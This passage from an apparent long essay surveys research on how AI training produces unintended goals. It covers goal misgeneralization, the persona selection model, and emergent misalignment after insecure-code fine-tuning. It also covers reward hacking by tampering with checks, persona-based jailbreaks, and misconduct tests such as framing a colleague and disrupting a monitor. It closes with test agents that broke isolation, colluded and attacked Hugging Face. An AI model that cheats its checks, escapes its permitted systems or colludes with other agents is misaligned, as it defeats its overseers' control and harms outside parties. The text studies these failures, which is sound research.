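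Belrose and Pope are right about the equal odds, and nobody should quote the 1 in 4,096 as a probability. But their comparison proves less than they claim. The CoinRun agents also did well on new levels, as long as the coin was at the end. The rule they had learned works on such levels, and so does "go to the coin". Knowing that networks generalize well to situations like those in training therefore doesn't help us tell which of the two goals they will learn. Carlsmith's looser version still holds for that reason, although the 25 percent is a judgment that no count supports.

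### What training favors

Neural networks tend to learn simple rules. Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis demonstrated this in 2018 with a small network that, like the factory gate, takes yes-or-no inputs, but has seven of them. Seven inputs allow about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> different rules. The researchers repeatedly set the network's parameters at random and recorded which rule each setting produced. Simple rules came up again and again, whereas almost no rule would have come up twice if all were equally likely. Many more parameter settings produce a simple rule than a complicated one, so gradient descent has many more ways to arrive at a simple rule.

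This simplicity bias is a large part of why networks work on new data, but it also causes goal misgeneralization. Harshay Shah and colleagues found in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) that a network can rely entirely on the simplest feature that predicts the answer and ignore more complicated ones, sometimes even when those predict it better. "Go right", for example, is simpler than "find the coin". Whether this bias favors what humans intend depends on how simple those intentions are for the network, which is hard to judge from outside. One of Langosco's agents, which had learned to find a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time, so color mattered more than shape. In later maze experiments, shape usually mattered more.

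Those later experiments are the most systematic so far. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular color and shape, most of them in two stages with a different object in each. They then offered every agent 276 pairs of objects, including colors and shapes it had never seen. The agents had consistent preferences, even though nothing in training determined what they should do with most of these pairs. In about 90 percent of the remaining pairs, a single score for each object, fitted to some of the choices, predicted which object an agent would choose more often.

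The agents' preferences also depended on their earlier training. They still preferred features of the first goal after the second stage of training, even when the second goal lacked them. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents relied on it and learned much less about whatever was new, so reversing the two stages could change what an agent ended up pursuing. This fits Anthropic's result with the cheeses, and it gives some support to both sides on evolution. Early drives can outlast later training, as Yudkowsky and Soares say happened with people, but AI training differs from evolution in that developers choose the order of the stages.

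Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, have a mathematical account of why an early lead matters. They treat a model as a mixture of several policies, each with a weight that gives the probability that the model acts on it. In their simplified version, the policies themselves are fixed, and reinforcement learning changes only the weights:

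push on a policy = its current weight × (its average reward − the average reward of the mixture)

Policies that earn less than the best one die out. But two policies that earn the same reward do not stay level, because the one with more weight gets the bigger push. Suppose that a model starts with a 10 percent chance of acting on the intended policy and a 30 percent chance of acting on an unintended policy that scores just as well in training. For the rest of the time it acts on a useless policy that scores nothing. The equation then gives this course of training:

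| | Intended policy | Unintended policy | Useless policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Early in training | 12% | 54% | 34% |
| Later | 10% | 79% | 11% |
| When the useless policy is nearly gone | 4% | 95% | 1% |

The intended policy was almost eliminated even though it always earned full reward. If the starting weights of the two successful policies had been swapped, the same reward would have made the intended one dominant. Real training also changes the policies themselves, so these numbers are only an illustration of how a correct reward can amplify a difference that already existed between policies.

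Barzdukas and colleagues also built a small language model to behave this way. They taught it to answer either as "Alice", who answers questions labeled A correctly and refuses questions labeled B, or as "Bob", who does the reverse. They then rewarded correct answers to questions labeled A. Accuracy on these rose from 40 to 63 percent, while accuracy on the same questions labeled B fell from 40 percent to zero. The drop came from training selecting Alice, not from the model losing the answers. The researchers don't expect natural failures to look much like this, since they put both characters there themselves.

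### Can anyone test the prediction?

Mechanize's founders make a more basic objection, that no observation could prove Yudkowsky and Soares wrong. Millions of people use AI every day in situations that training never covered, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares respond that a model trained to act friendly will act friendly, whatever its motives are. Barnett and the other founders say the same argument could be made about a colleague who brings cookies to the office. The cookies might be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without specific evidence.

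Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence in the book's online appendix, including models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks, and flattered users excessively. Barnett and colleagues answer that this bad behavior is all thoroughly human and supports a theory of human drives better than one of alien drives. S.K. disagrees, citing GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that developed an obsession with spirals and got users to post about it. S.K. also argues that today's models have no reason to attempt a takeover because they couldn't survive without people. That may be true, but it is the kind of reply Barnett and colleagues complain about, since it explains why the evidence is missing without supplying any.

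The complaint is fair to the strongest claim, that the resulting goals will be alien enough to be fatal, because no maze experiment tests that directly. It is unfair to the weaker claim that training can leave a system with a goal that fits the training but departs from it later. This is a testable prediction, and Langosco and colleagues tested it and found it correct. Shah and colleagues concede that the idea of goal misgeneralization can't be used to predict whether training will produce the intended goal or another one.

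Brown and Young have begun to make such predictions. They model an agent's preferences with a few numbers that change during training, and from the training history alone they can forecast fairly accurately what the agent will pursue in mazes unlike those it trained in. The method also works for kinds of training they did not use to develop it. This is evidence against the claim that such goals are "practically impossible to predict", though so far only for small agents and colored shapes. Developers could try the same with language models by writing down how a new model will act in a kind of situation missing from its training, then checking whether it does. If their forecasts stayed accurate as models became more capable, Yudkowsky and Soares's claim would be hard to defend. If the forecasts got worse, Mechanize's founders would have the specific evidence they ask for.

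## What learning from human text contributes

To predict how a language model will act in a new situation, developers need a theory of what its training has taught it. One theory starts from the human text used in pretraining. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the assistant. They credit the idea to earlier writers, including Andreas and the pseudonymous janus in 2022, Hubinger and Shanahan in 2023, Byrnes in 2024 and nostalgebraist in 2025.

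If the theory is right, a language model's motives come mostly from the people, fictional characters and fictional machines in its training text. Those motives could still be bad. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behavior to arise from familiar traits, such as ambition, paranoia and resentment. Yudkowsky and Soares expect far stranger motives, so evidence for the theory counts against part of their argument.

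### Why predicting text produces characters

What people write depends on what they want and believe, so a model that predicts text well has to keep track of both. Marks and colleagues give an example from a pretrained model, a story in which Linda asks David for a job reference without knowing that he wants the same job, and he writes her a lukewarm one. To complete a story like this sensibly, the model needs some representation of what each character wants and what Linda doesn't know.

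*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across everything one speaker writes. Someone may write formally at work and casually to friends, but with the same values. A model that has inferred who is speaking can better predict what they will write next.

A pretrained model can play an assistant even before post-training. In 2021, researchers placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before a user's question, which made the text likely to continue with a helpful reply. Post-training adjusts the model's parameters so that it replies this way without the samples. On this theory, the user is talking to something like a character in a story, and the model is more like the story's author. We can ask what a character in a novel wants, and use the answer to guess what they will do next, without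 assuming that the author wants the same thing.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* raises the worry that post-training assembles the assistant from fragments of many speakers. The resulting assistant could value things nobody intended it to value.

### How a few answers can change a character

Marks and colleagues predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would have given the answer in it. Training on the example should make the assistant more like that character, much as evidence changes the probability of a hypothesis.

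Some invented numbers show how fast this can happen. Suppose a model treats the assistant as 98 percent likely to be a careful engineer and 2 percent likely to be a malicious one. The careful engineer writes insecure code 1 percent of the time, and the malicious one 50 percent of the time. Each insecure answer then multiplies the odds of malice by 50:

odds of malicious to careful after *n* insecure answers = (2/98) × 50<sup>*n*</sup>

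The malicious engineer is about 50 percent likely after one insecure answer and about 98 percent likely after two. A malicious engineer would presumably do other harmful things too, so training only on code could change how the assistant answers questions about medicine or politics.

If the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps for a class on security, both engineers would have supplied it. The code would then be no evidence of which one wrote it, and the probability that it was the malicious one would stay at 2 percent. So the theory predicts that training on the same code will not cause the broader change if the training prompts ask for it. Marks and colleagues cite two 2025 papers on this technique, called inoculation prompting, and report that it does prevent the change. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a short public summary, compares training without the request to a child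 learning to bully, and training with it to a child learning to play a bully in a school play.

A real model doesn't contain a list of engineers with a probability for each. Marks and colleagues themselves think it is somewhat too strong to treat all later training as updating probabilities.

### From insecure code to general malice

The best-known evidence for the theory is an experiment that Jan Betley and colleagues published in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning that they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. The set contained 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each with an answer that had a security hole in it. Afterwards, the model also gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, and sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. (It can also grow out of reward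 hacking.)

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment on four models and trained a second copy of each on secure code for comparison. They asked every version eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and had GPT-4o score the answers from 0 to 100, where a higher score means better aligned:

| Model | Before | After secure code | After insecure code |
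|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Fine-tuning on secure code also lowered the scores of the two Qwen models, so part of their decline comes from fine-tuning of any kind. Fine-tuning on insecure code lowered every model's score much more.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) got the same result without code, by training GPT-4o on bad advice in any one of eight fields, including health, law and personal finance. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

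Wang and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the model using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into features, which often correspond to recognizable concepts. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the bad training. They strengthened each one in the original GPT-4o and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment.

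The most powerful of the ten features activates, in ordinary text, on quotations from morally questionable characters. Wang and colleagues named it "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned versions suppressed their bad behavior. Several of the other features represent sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

They also used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers. The model became broadly misaligned, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned playing a "bad boy" character. A score carries far less information than a worked example, so the model had probably learned most of this character in pretraining. Training a misaligned GPT-4o on only 120 examples of secure code left it with almost no misaligned answers.

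Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the villains in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They found similar features in four open models, searched a million web documents for text related to them, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Strengthening a single feature could make up to 62 percent of a well-behaved model's answers misaligned. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that the internal directions for character traits form early in pretraining and still steer the model after post-training.

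Costa and Vicente think a switch of character is only part of the explanation. They had each model answer a moral questionnaire as 100 different people, ten times per question. GPT-4o originally chose the lowest or highest rating in 19 percent of its answers. After training on insecure code, it did so in 73 percent, and the same character's answers to the same question varied more. The models showed no detectable loss of general knowledge. Costa and Vicente conclude that harmful training damages a model's ability to play distinct characters and may also move the assistant toward a darker one. But much of the damage may come from narrow training in general, since training on secure code raised GPT-4o's share of extreme answers to 48 percent.

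### Would the theory have fitted the opposite result?

In a forum discussion of *the persona selection model*, one critic objects that supporters could have explained the opposite result just as easily. Most people who write insecure code mean well and never learned to write it securely. If the models had stayed friendly, the critic says, supporters would have cited this fact and claimed another success.

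To include the objection in the invented example, we can move 10 percentage points of probability from the careful engineer to a well-meaning but badly trained one, who also writes insecure code half the time. The malicious engineer can then never become more than 17 percent likely, however many insecure answers the model is given, because the badly trained engineer explains them equally well.

One of the theory's authors replies that the code in the experiment doesn't look like a beginner's work, because the security holes have no apparent reason to be there. If the badly trained engineer would leave holes like these only 5 percent of the time, the malicious engineer is about 94 percent likely after two answers. The critic disagrees and says developers make such mistakes every day.

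The critic is right that the prediction depends on who writes such code in the training text, and the prediction would have been more impressive if someone had measured that first. Supporters would have had more trouble explaining either possible result of another experiment. Researchers trained a model to use outdated names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, for example by saying that the United States has 38 states. Old bird names are surely more common in old books, so a supporter could hardly have claimed a success if the model had kept giving present-day answers.

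### Where the assistant sits among the characters

Language models sometimes talk as if they were human in ordinary use. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why people crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, which ran a vending business, promised to deliver a customer's order in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. Marks and colleagues attribute such remarks to the many human characters that the model draws on to play the assistant.

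Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped these characters in three open models. They told each model to play 275 roles, asked the same 240 questions in every role, and recorded the model's average internal activity for each. The roles differed most along one dimension, with roles such as the bard, the ghost and the leviathan at one end and the evaluator, the reviewer and the consultant at the other. The default assistant was close to the consultant's end. They call the direction from the average role to the assistant the Assistant Axis.

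Lu and colleagues then pushed the models along this axis. If someone tells Qwen 3 32B that it is an economist and asks where it comes from, it normally answers that it is a language model developed in China. When the researchers pushed it away from the assistant's end, it said that it was born in São Paulo. They also applied the axis to pretrained models that had never been trained as assistants. When they pushed these toward the assistant's end, their text described more helpful human roles, such as therapist and consultant. Post-training therefore seems to have built the assistant largely from kinds of people that the pretrained model could already portray.

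Post-training doesn't hold the model firmly in the assistant role. In simulated conversations, the models stayed close to that role while they helped with code, but drifted away when the user was in emotional distress or pressed them about their own nature. One such conversation ended with Llama 3.3 70B encouraging a distressed user's thoughts of suicide. Drift is not always harmful. The roles of angel and demon are about equally far from the assistant, but a model gives more harmful answers when it plays the demon.

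Users can also deliberately move a model away from the assistant persona. When prompts told the models to play a character likely to comply with harmful requests, the models gave harmful answers 65 to 89 percent of the time, compared with less than 5 percent for the same kinds of request alone. Lu and colleagues cut the rate by nearly 60 percent, without making the models less capable, by limiting how far the models' internal activity could move along the axis.

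We can call something a model's goal only if it shows up in the model's choices across different situations. If a long conversation can replace the assistant character with another, evidence about the assistant's goals is little help in predicting what the model will do afterward.

### Stories about AI

Because the assistant is an AI, a model can also base the character on the AIs in its training text, many of which are villains. Marks and colleagues report a test that began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a remark about hiding its secret goal. The model completed the sentence with "making paperclips". Its training probably never rewarded an interest in paperclips, but writers on AI risk have used the example for years. The model had probably learned from them what a secret goal should be.

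In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested whether such text changes behavior. They trained small language models (6.9 billion parameters each) from scratch and varied what the models read about AI. One model read ordinary web text, and another read web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For two more, they added millions of invented documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AIs in high-stakes situations behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

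The researchers then gave the models thousands of scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned choice. The added documents described situations like those in the first set of scenarios, but the researchers wrote none for the second set. The models chose the misaligned action this often:

| What the model read about AI | Scenarios like those in the documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
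| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones, and worked better than removing the subject from the training text. In many of the good documents, an AI considers a harmful action and decides against it. A model trained on almost no text about AI in such situations has no example of that decision to follow.

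The difference partly survived post-training. Tice and colleagues gave all the models the same post-training, then told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model that had read good examples chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, against 34 percent for the model that had read ordinary web text. But the model that had read extra documents about bad AIs also did better than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may more easily target bad behavior that a model learned early. Bad examples did have a lasting effect on some versions that read them only near the end of pretraining.

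Marks and colleagues oversimplify when they cite this study as evidence that training on text about bad AIs leads to a worse assistant. The models were small, answered multiple-choice questions, and had none of the reinforcement learning that leading developers now use. In OpenAI's experiment with a larger model, such effects tended to disappear after training in reasoning. The good examples also did not protect the models in the study from emergent misalignment. The study does show that text about AI can influence a model's predictions of how an AI will behave, which gives developers a way to supply traits that few human characters have.

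### Mistakes no person would make

Some model behavior doesn't resemble that of any human character. Models with advanced mathematical skills have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, or miscounted the letter *r* in "strawberry". When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it confirmed the sum in its private reasoning, answered that the sum was incorrect, then apologized and said it was correct. People rarely reverse themselves like this about a simple fact.

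Marks and colleagues reply that an author's limits also limit the characters. If someone in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the novelist may not know better. Similarly, a model that cannot count letters cannot portray an assistant who can. They think Claude Haiku 4.5 was combining two inconsistent ideas of the assistant, as someone who says "no" to simple yes-or-no arithmetic questions and as someone who knows the answer.

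They give a similar explanation for certain strings of near-gibberish that make a model comply with harmful requests. Such a string wouldn't persuade any sensible character, so they compare its effect to getting the character's author drunk.

This defense is plausible for miscounted letters, but a supporter could use it to excuse almost anything odd that a model does. It would be more convincing with a rule for telling a badly played character from a strange motive, perhaps based on where the errors lead. Errors caused by a lack of skill should become rarer as models improve, and should not favor any particular outcome. If a strange motive is the cause, the errors should keep leading toward the same outcome, and a more capable model should be better at reaching it.

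A model can also talk like a person but compute quite differently. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how one of its models added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one.

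Carlsmith would not consider the model less human-like for using the unusual method, because it produces the same behavior as the ordinary one. The model's explanation is more troubling, because the model had learned from human text how people explain addition and gave that explanation even though it had added another way. It could also describe its motives the way people describe theirs, so its own account of why it did something is weak evidence of the real reason.

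### Preferences that may not be motives

If asking a model about its motives is unreliable, researchers can study its choices instead. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The models had to pick the one they preferred by answering only "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders, then assigned each outcome the utility that best fitted the answers.

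Larger models gave more consistent answers. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of the sampled triples were contradictory, meaning that the model preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models develop real value systems, some of them disturbing. They calculate that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it values its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

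No developer is likely to have chosen these values, so they would be good examples of unintended goals if the models acted on them. But part of the pattern may come from forcing the models to choose. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports results for 24 models that could also answer that they had no preference or that it depends. When stating their preferences, they gave one of these neutral answers between 48 and 100 percent of the time, depending on the model.

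The size of the preferences also depends on the wording of the question. In one rerun of the experiment, GPT-4o counted about six American lives as equal to one Japanese life. When the question made clear that the people who were not saved would die, the ratio fell below two to one.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether such preferences motivate a model to do anything. They first confirmed that seven models had consistent rankings. Then they gave the models writing tasks, such as essays and grant proposals, and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won a competition. AI judges compared pairs of entries, one written for an outcome the model ranked high and one for an outcome it ranked low, without being told which was which.

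The judges preferred the entry written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better work, since entries written after an instruction to try hard beat entries written without one 76.8 percent of the time.

The models did do worse when winning would fund a harmful cause, which post-training had probably taught them to oppose. Their entries then won only 40.5 percent of the time against entries with no sponsor. An aversion that developers trained on purpose therefore seems to affect how well a model works, while the rankings that Mazeika and colleagues discovered had no measurable effect. Mazeika and colleagues do have some evidence from free-form answers, in which the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60 percent of the time, but naming a favorite is much closer to answering a questionnaire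 than to working for an outcome.

It is also unclear whose preferences these are. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) describes measuring one model's preferences among 500 tasks, both in its default role and under 15 personas, to select personas whose preferences differ from the assistant's. A ranking obtained from the assistant may apply only to that persona.

### Is there anything behind the character?

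Marks and colleagues leave open whether anything besides the persona has aims. At one extreme, the model plays the assistant for its own reasons and could stop doing so in a situation unlike those in training. Researchers often draw such a model as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, wearing a mask. At the other extreme, the model is a neutral simulator that produces the assistant's behavior much as the laws of physics produce a person's, and has no more aims than those laws do. In that case, making the assistant safe would be enough to make the whole system safe.

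An intermediate possibility is that a system pursues a goal through the way it switches between characters, even if no character has that goal. Suppose a model can play one character who knows about events up to 2025 and another whose knowledge stops in 2020, and developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to switch to the second character whenever the Olympics come up. The system as a whole would then be deceiving the user, even though the character was telling the truth. A model trained to keep users talking might similarly learn to switch characters until one of them holds the user's attention, although none of the characters has that aim.

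Marks and colleagues give some reasons to favor the simulator. Pretraining already provides characters who can pursue goals, so training can probably adapt one of them more easily than it can build a new source of goals, much as evolution turned the same forelimb bones into arms and wings. Models also show few signs of goals outside conversation. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if it were part of a computer file. But training can also produce goal-directed behavior without a human character to copy, as it does in programs that learn chess or Go by reinforcement learning alone.

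One experiment shows how hard this is to decide. The researchers wrote a message in which a user promises to flip a coin. If it lands heads, the model will solve a probability puzzle, a kind of task it prefers. If it lands tails, the model will work out how to poison a city's water supply. The message stops just before the result, and the model has to continue it. Because the model is writing the user's words, the assistant's preferences should not affect the result. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. The same tendency appeared across 50 versions with different tasks and with the sides swapped, while the pretrained model usually gave each side about an even chance.

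This is evidence against a perfectly neutral simulator. It fits the masked alien view if the model itself has these preferences, but it also fits the simulator view if the assistant's traits have carried over to the other characters. The test can't separate the two explanations because the outcome the model favored is also the one the assistant would want.

A better test would look for an aim that no character has. Researchers could have a model play characters with opposite wishes and give each of them chances to influence the same outcome. If the model is a simulator, its choices should change with the character. If it kept steering toward an outcome that none of the characters wanted, and found new ways to do so when researchers blocked the old ones, something other than a character would be pursuing that outcome. Researchers would need to block the old ways because a simple habit of switching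 characters could also produce a steady bias, but it probably would not produce new ways around an obstacle.

A negative result would be less informative, since a masked alien might not reveal itself until it had something to gain. Some kinds of bad behavior are not useful evidence either, because, as one of the authors points out in the forum discussion, either a character or something behind it could seek power or cheat on tests.

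The answer may also change as developers do more post-training, which gives a model more chances to acquire aims that don't belong to any character. Developers greatly increased post-training during 2025, and Marks and colleagues did not notice their theory becoming less accurate at predicting what models do. They still think it plausible that the theory will become much less useful.

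## What training on results changes

A model that imitates people mostly does things that some person might do. Reinforcement learning on hard tasks loosens that limit, because it rewards results however the model gets them. If the checker tests only the final answer, a model that copies it from a stolen answer key gets the same reward as one that works out an original proof. Developers value this kind of training because the model finds methods it was never shown, but these can include methods that nobody would approve of.

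### What an impossible task teaches

Suppose a model writes programs and an automatic check decides whether each one passes. At the start of training, the model tampers with the check in 10 of every 1,000 attempts, and the tampering always works. How often it passes honestly depends on the problem:

| Problem | Honest passes in 1,000 attempts | Passes by tampering | Tampering as a share of all passes |
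|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| Hard | 1 | 10 | 91% |
| Impossible | 0 | 10 | 100% |

If the model only imitated examples in which 1 percent of programmers tampered, it would tamper about 1 percent of the time on all three problems. Reinforcement learning instead reinforces whatever the model did in the attempts that passed. On the hard problem, ten out of eleven passing attempts are cheats, so the model mostly learns to cheat.

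A model trained on results can learn to tamper with the check that scores its work. This is a form of reward hacking, and it can happen without anyone encouraging it on purpose. Developers can't avoid it by using only easy problems, because a model learns little from problems it already solves. They can repair the check once they notice the tampering, but until then each successful cheat makes another more likely.

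### Are today's models nice only because people are?

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that current models are mild mainly because they imitate people, and that a system built mainly on reinforcement learning would be ruthless.

In pretraining, when the next letter in the text is "a", the model is directly adjusted to be more likely to write "a". Byrnes thinks nothing in a human brain works like this. People copy others only when they want to. For example, someone may take up skateboarding because a person they admire does it, but avoid it if the skateboarder is someone they despise.

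Byrnes then imagines how a mind without social drives would see a man called Ahmed queuing for ice cream. The mind would learn that queuing leads to ice cream, but it would not want to queue unless it already liked ice cream. Like the con artist who understands honesty, it could know all about kindness and be kind only when that was useful. Most people find such a mind hard to imagine because their own social drives make them care about fitting in.

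To estimate how much of current models' ability comes from imitation, Byrnes uses invented numbers for a difficult mathematical proof. In this example, a network with random parameters has a 10<sup>−50</sup> chance of producing the proof. Pretraining raises the chance to 0.1 percent, training on human or AI feedback to 1 percent, and reinforcement learning with automatic checks to 30 percent. Pretraining therefore accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 powers of ten in the total increase, or 95 percent. Byrnes concludes that post-training mostly selects among patterns of behavior that the model already had.

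That measures skill, though, and motives could depend on the remaining 5 percent. If a model tampers in one attempt out of 100, a hundredfold increase in that rate would be enough to make it tamper every time.

Byrnes expects training on results to make betrayal more likely. In this account, a pretrained model has some nice behavior that stays nice, a little that would turn to betrayal if a good opportunity arose, and a lot that is rude or incoherent. Training on human approval removes the rude and incoherent behavior, but it doesn't distinguish lasting niceness from the temporary kind, so their ratio stays as favorable as it was in human text. Training on results then rewards success by any means, which favors the behavior that would turn to betrayal.

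Penalties for bad conduct may not help much, because overseers can penalize only what they notice. Such penalties are equally consistent with the rules "don't do bad things" and "don't get caught", and Byrnes thinks a strong learner would end up learning the second.

Byrnes's full argument is about brain-like AGI, which would never imitate text. Its desires would come from a reward written in computer code, and a reward taken literally can be satisfied in ways its designers didn't intend. One program, for example, paused a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing. Byrnes thinks a better reward could make a brain-like AGI care about people, and is trying to work out what that reward would be. Byrnes doesn't think current models are secretly plotting, but expects the danger to grow as they depend less on imitation.

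### Does more of this training make models worse?

The best reply is that developers can score conduct as well as results in the same training, and can start from a model that has already learned a great deal of human decency. If competence always required ruthlessness, newer models should generally behave worse than older ones, but some recent evidence suggests the opposite.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic later built a similar test that a model could pass only by going outside the permitted systems. In that test, Claude Mythos 5, the model in the worst incident, was willing to do something severely harmful about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

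Anthropic also measured biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies what it is doing. This did not become more common during reinforcement learning. Adding alignment training tasks made it rarer, even on a test that Anthropic had kept out of training. Pachocki similarly reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol.

These results are good evidence that training for competence doesn't always produce the same amount of bad behavior, but they don't show that it can avoid bad behavior entirely. A rate of 30 percent is still very high, both companies were judging their own products, and Anthropic warns that behavior in a simulation may not carry over to the real world. The reply also doesn't apply to a system that never imitated people, which is the case that worries Byrnes most. But as long as pretraining remains the cheapest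 source of ability, developers have a strong commercial reason to keep it.

### Can cheating change the rest of a model's behavior?

A model that learns to cheat on programming tasks may also start to misbehave in other ways. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks from the company's real training program in which those cheats worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in tests that had nothing to do with programming. The persona theory would explain this as the model taking on the character of a cheat.

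Ordinary safety training, which uses chat-style conversations, made the model behave well in conversation but not when it worked as an agent. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported three remedies that worked: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting, which here meant telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable.

Outsiders could not repeat the experiment exactly, because Anthropic keeps Claude's parameters and training tasks private. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports a similar experiment on four models that anyone can download: two sizes of Olmo and two of GPT-OSS. In one version, the researchers described the cheats in the model's instructions and told it not to use them. All four models still learned to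 cheat under most settings.

In another version, the instructions did not mention the cheats. The models had instead read about 70,000 invented documents that described them, such as news articles and blog posts. Both Olmo models learned to cheat, and neither GPT-OSS model did. The researchers trained each model twice and put it through six tests of misconduct. The Olmo models misbehaved this often:

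| Model | Average over six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

The change was narrower than the average suggests. In the worst run, a single test, on framing a colleague, accounts for more than four-fifths of it. Some of the misconduct also had causes other than learning to cheat. The documents made the larger Olmo model behave worse before it had any chance to cheat, and the smaller one's misconduct rose slightly even when the researchers gave it the same training with the cheats disabled. In a third version, which combined the documents with the instructions, the largest GPT-OSS model learned to cheat and then scored better on the tests than before.

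Golechha and colleagues conclude that models consistently learned to cheat, but that the cheating did not consistently spread to other misconduct. A developer who finds that a model has learned to cheat therefore has reason to check for other misconduct, but can't assume it is there. The open models were smaller than Anthropic's and were trained differently, which may be why the effect was weaker.

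### Two ways to train good conduct

Pachocki distinguishes two kinds of alignment. Goal alignment is whether a model tries to do what someone asks. Value alignment is whether it keeps to broad principles, such as honesty, when its instructions are unclear or the situation is new. Pachocki considers value alignment more important in the long run and describes two ways developers now train for it.

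Developers can score a model's behavior during reinforcement learning, usually with another AI model as the judge. This works well on average, but the good behavior may not carry over to situations that training didn't cover.

Developers can also draw on the good characters that a model knows from human text. Pachocki worries that their influence may not survive further training. If a model with decent habits of thought has to achieve very hard objectives, it can learn to change its reasoning until it permits whatever achieves them.

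Byrnes would expect both failures, because in each case the pressure for results is stronger than the training in conduct. Both seem to have happened in 2026, outside any experiment designed to produce them.

### What the agents at Hugging Face were after

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from one another. Each had to obtain a secret piece of data by using one particular flaw. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its tasks cannot be solved that way.

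About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the agents' motives in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of the researchers work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95 percent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and nearly all the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

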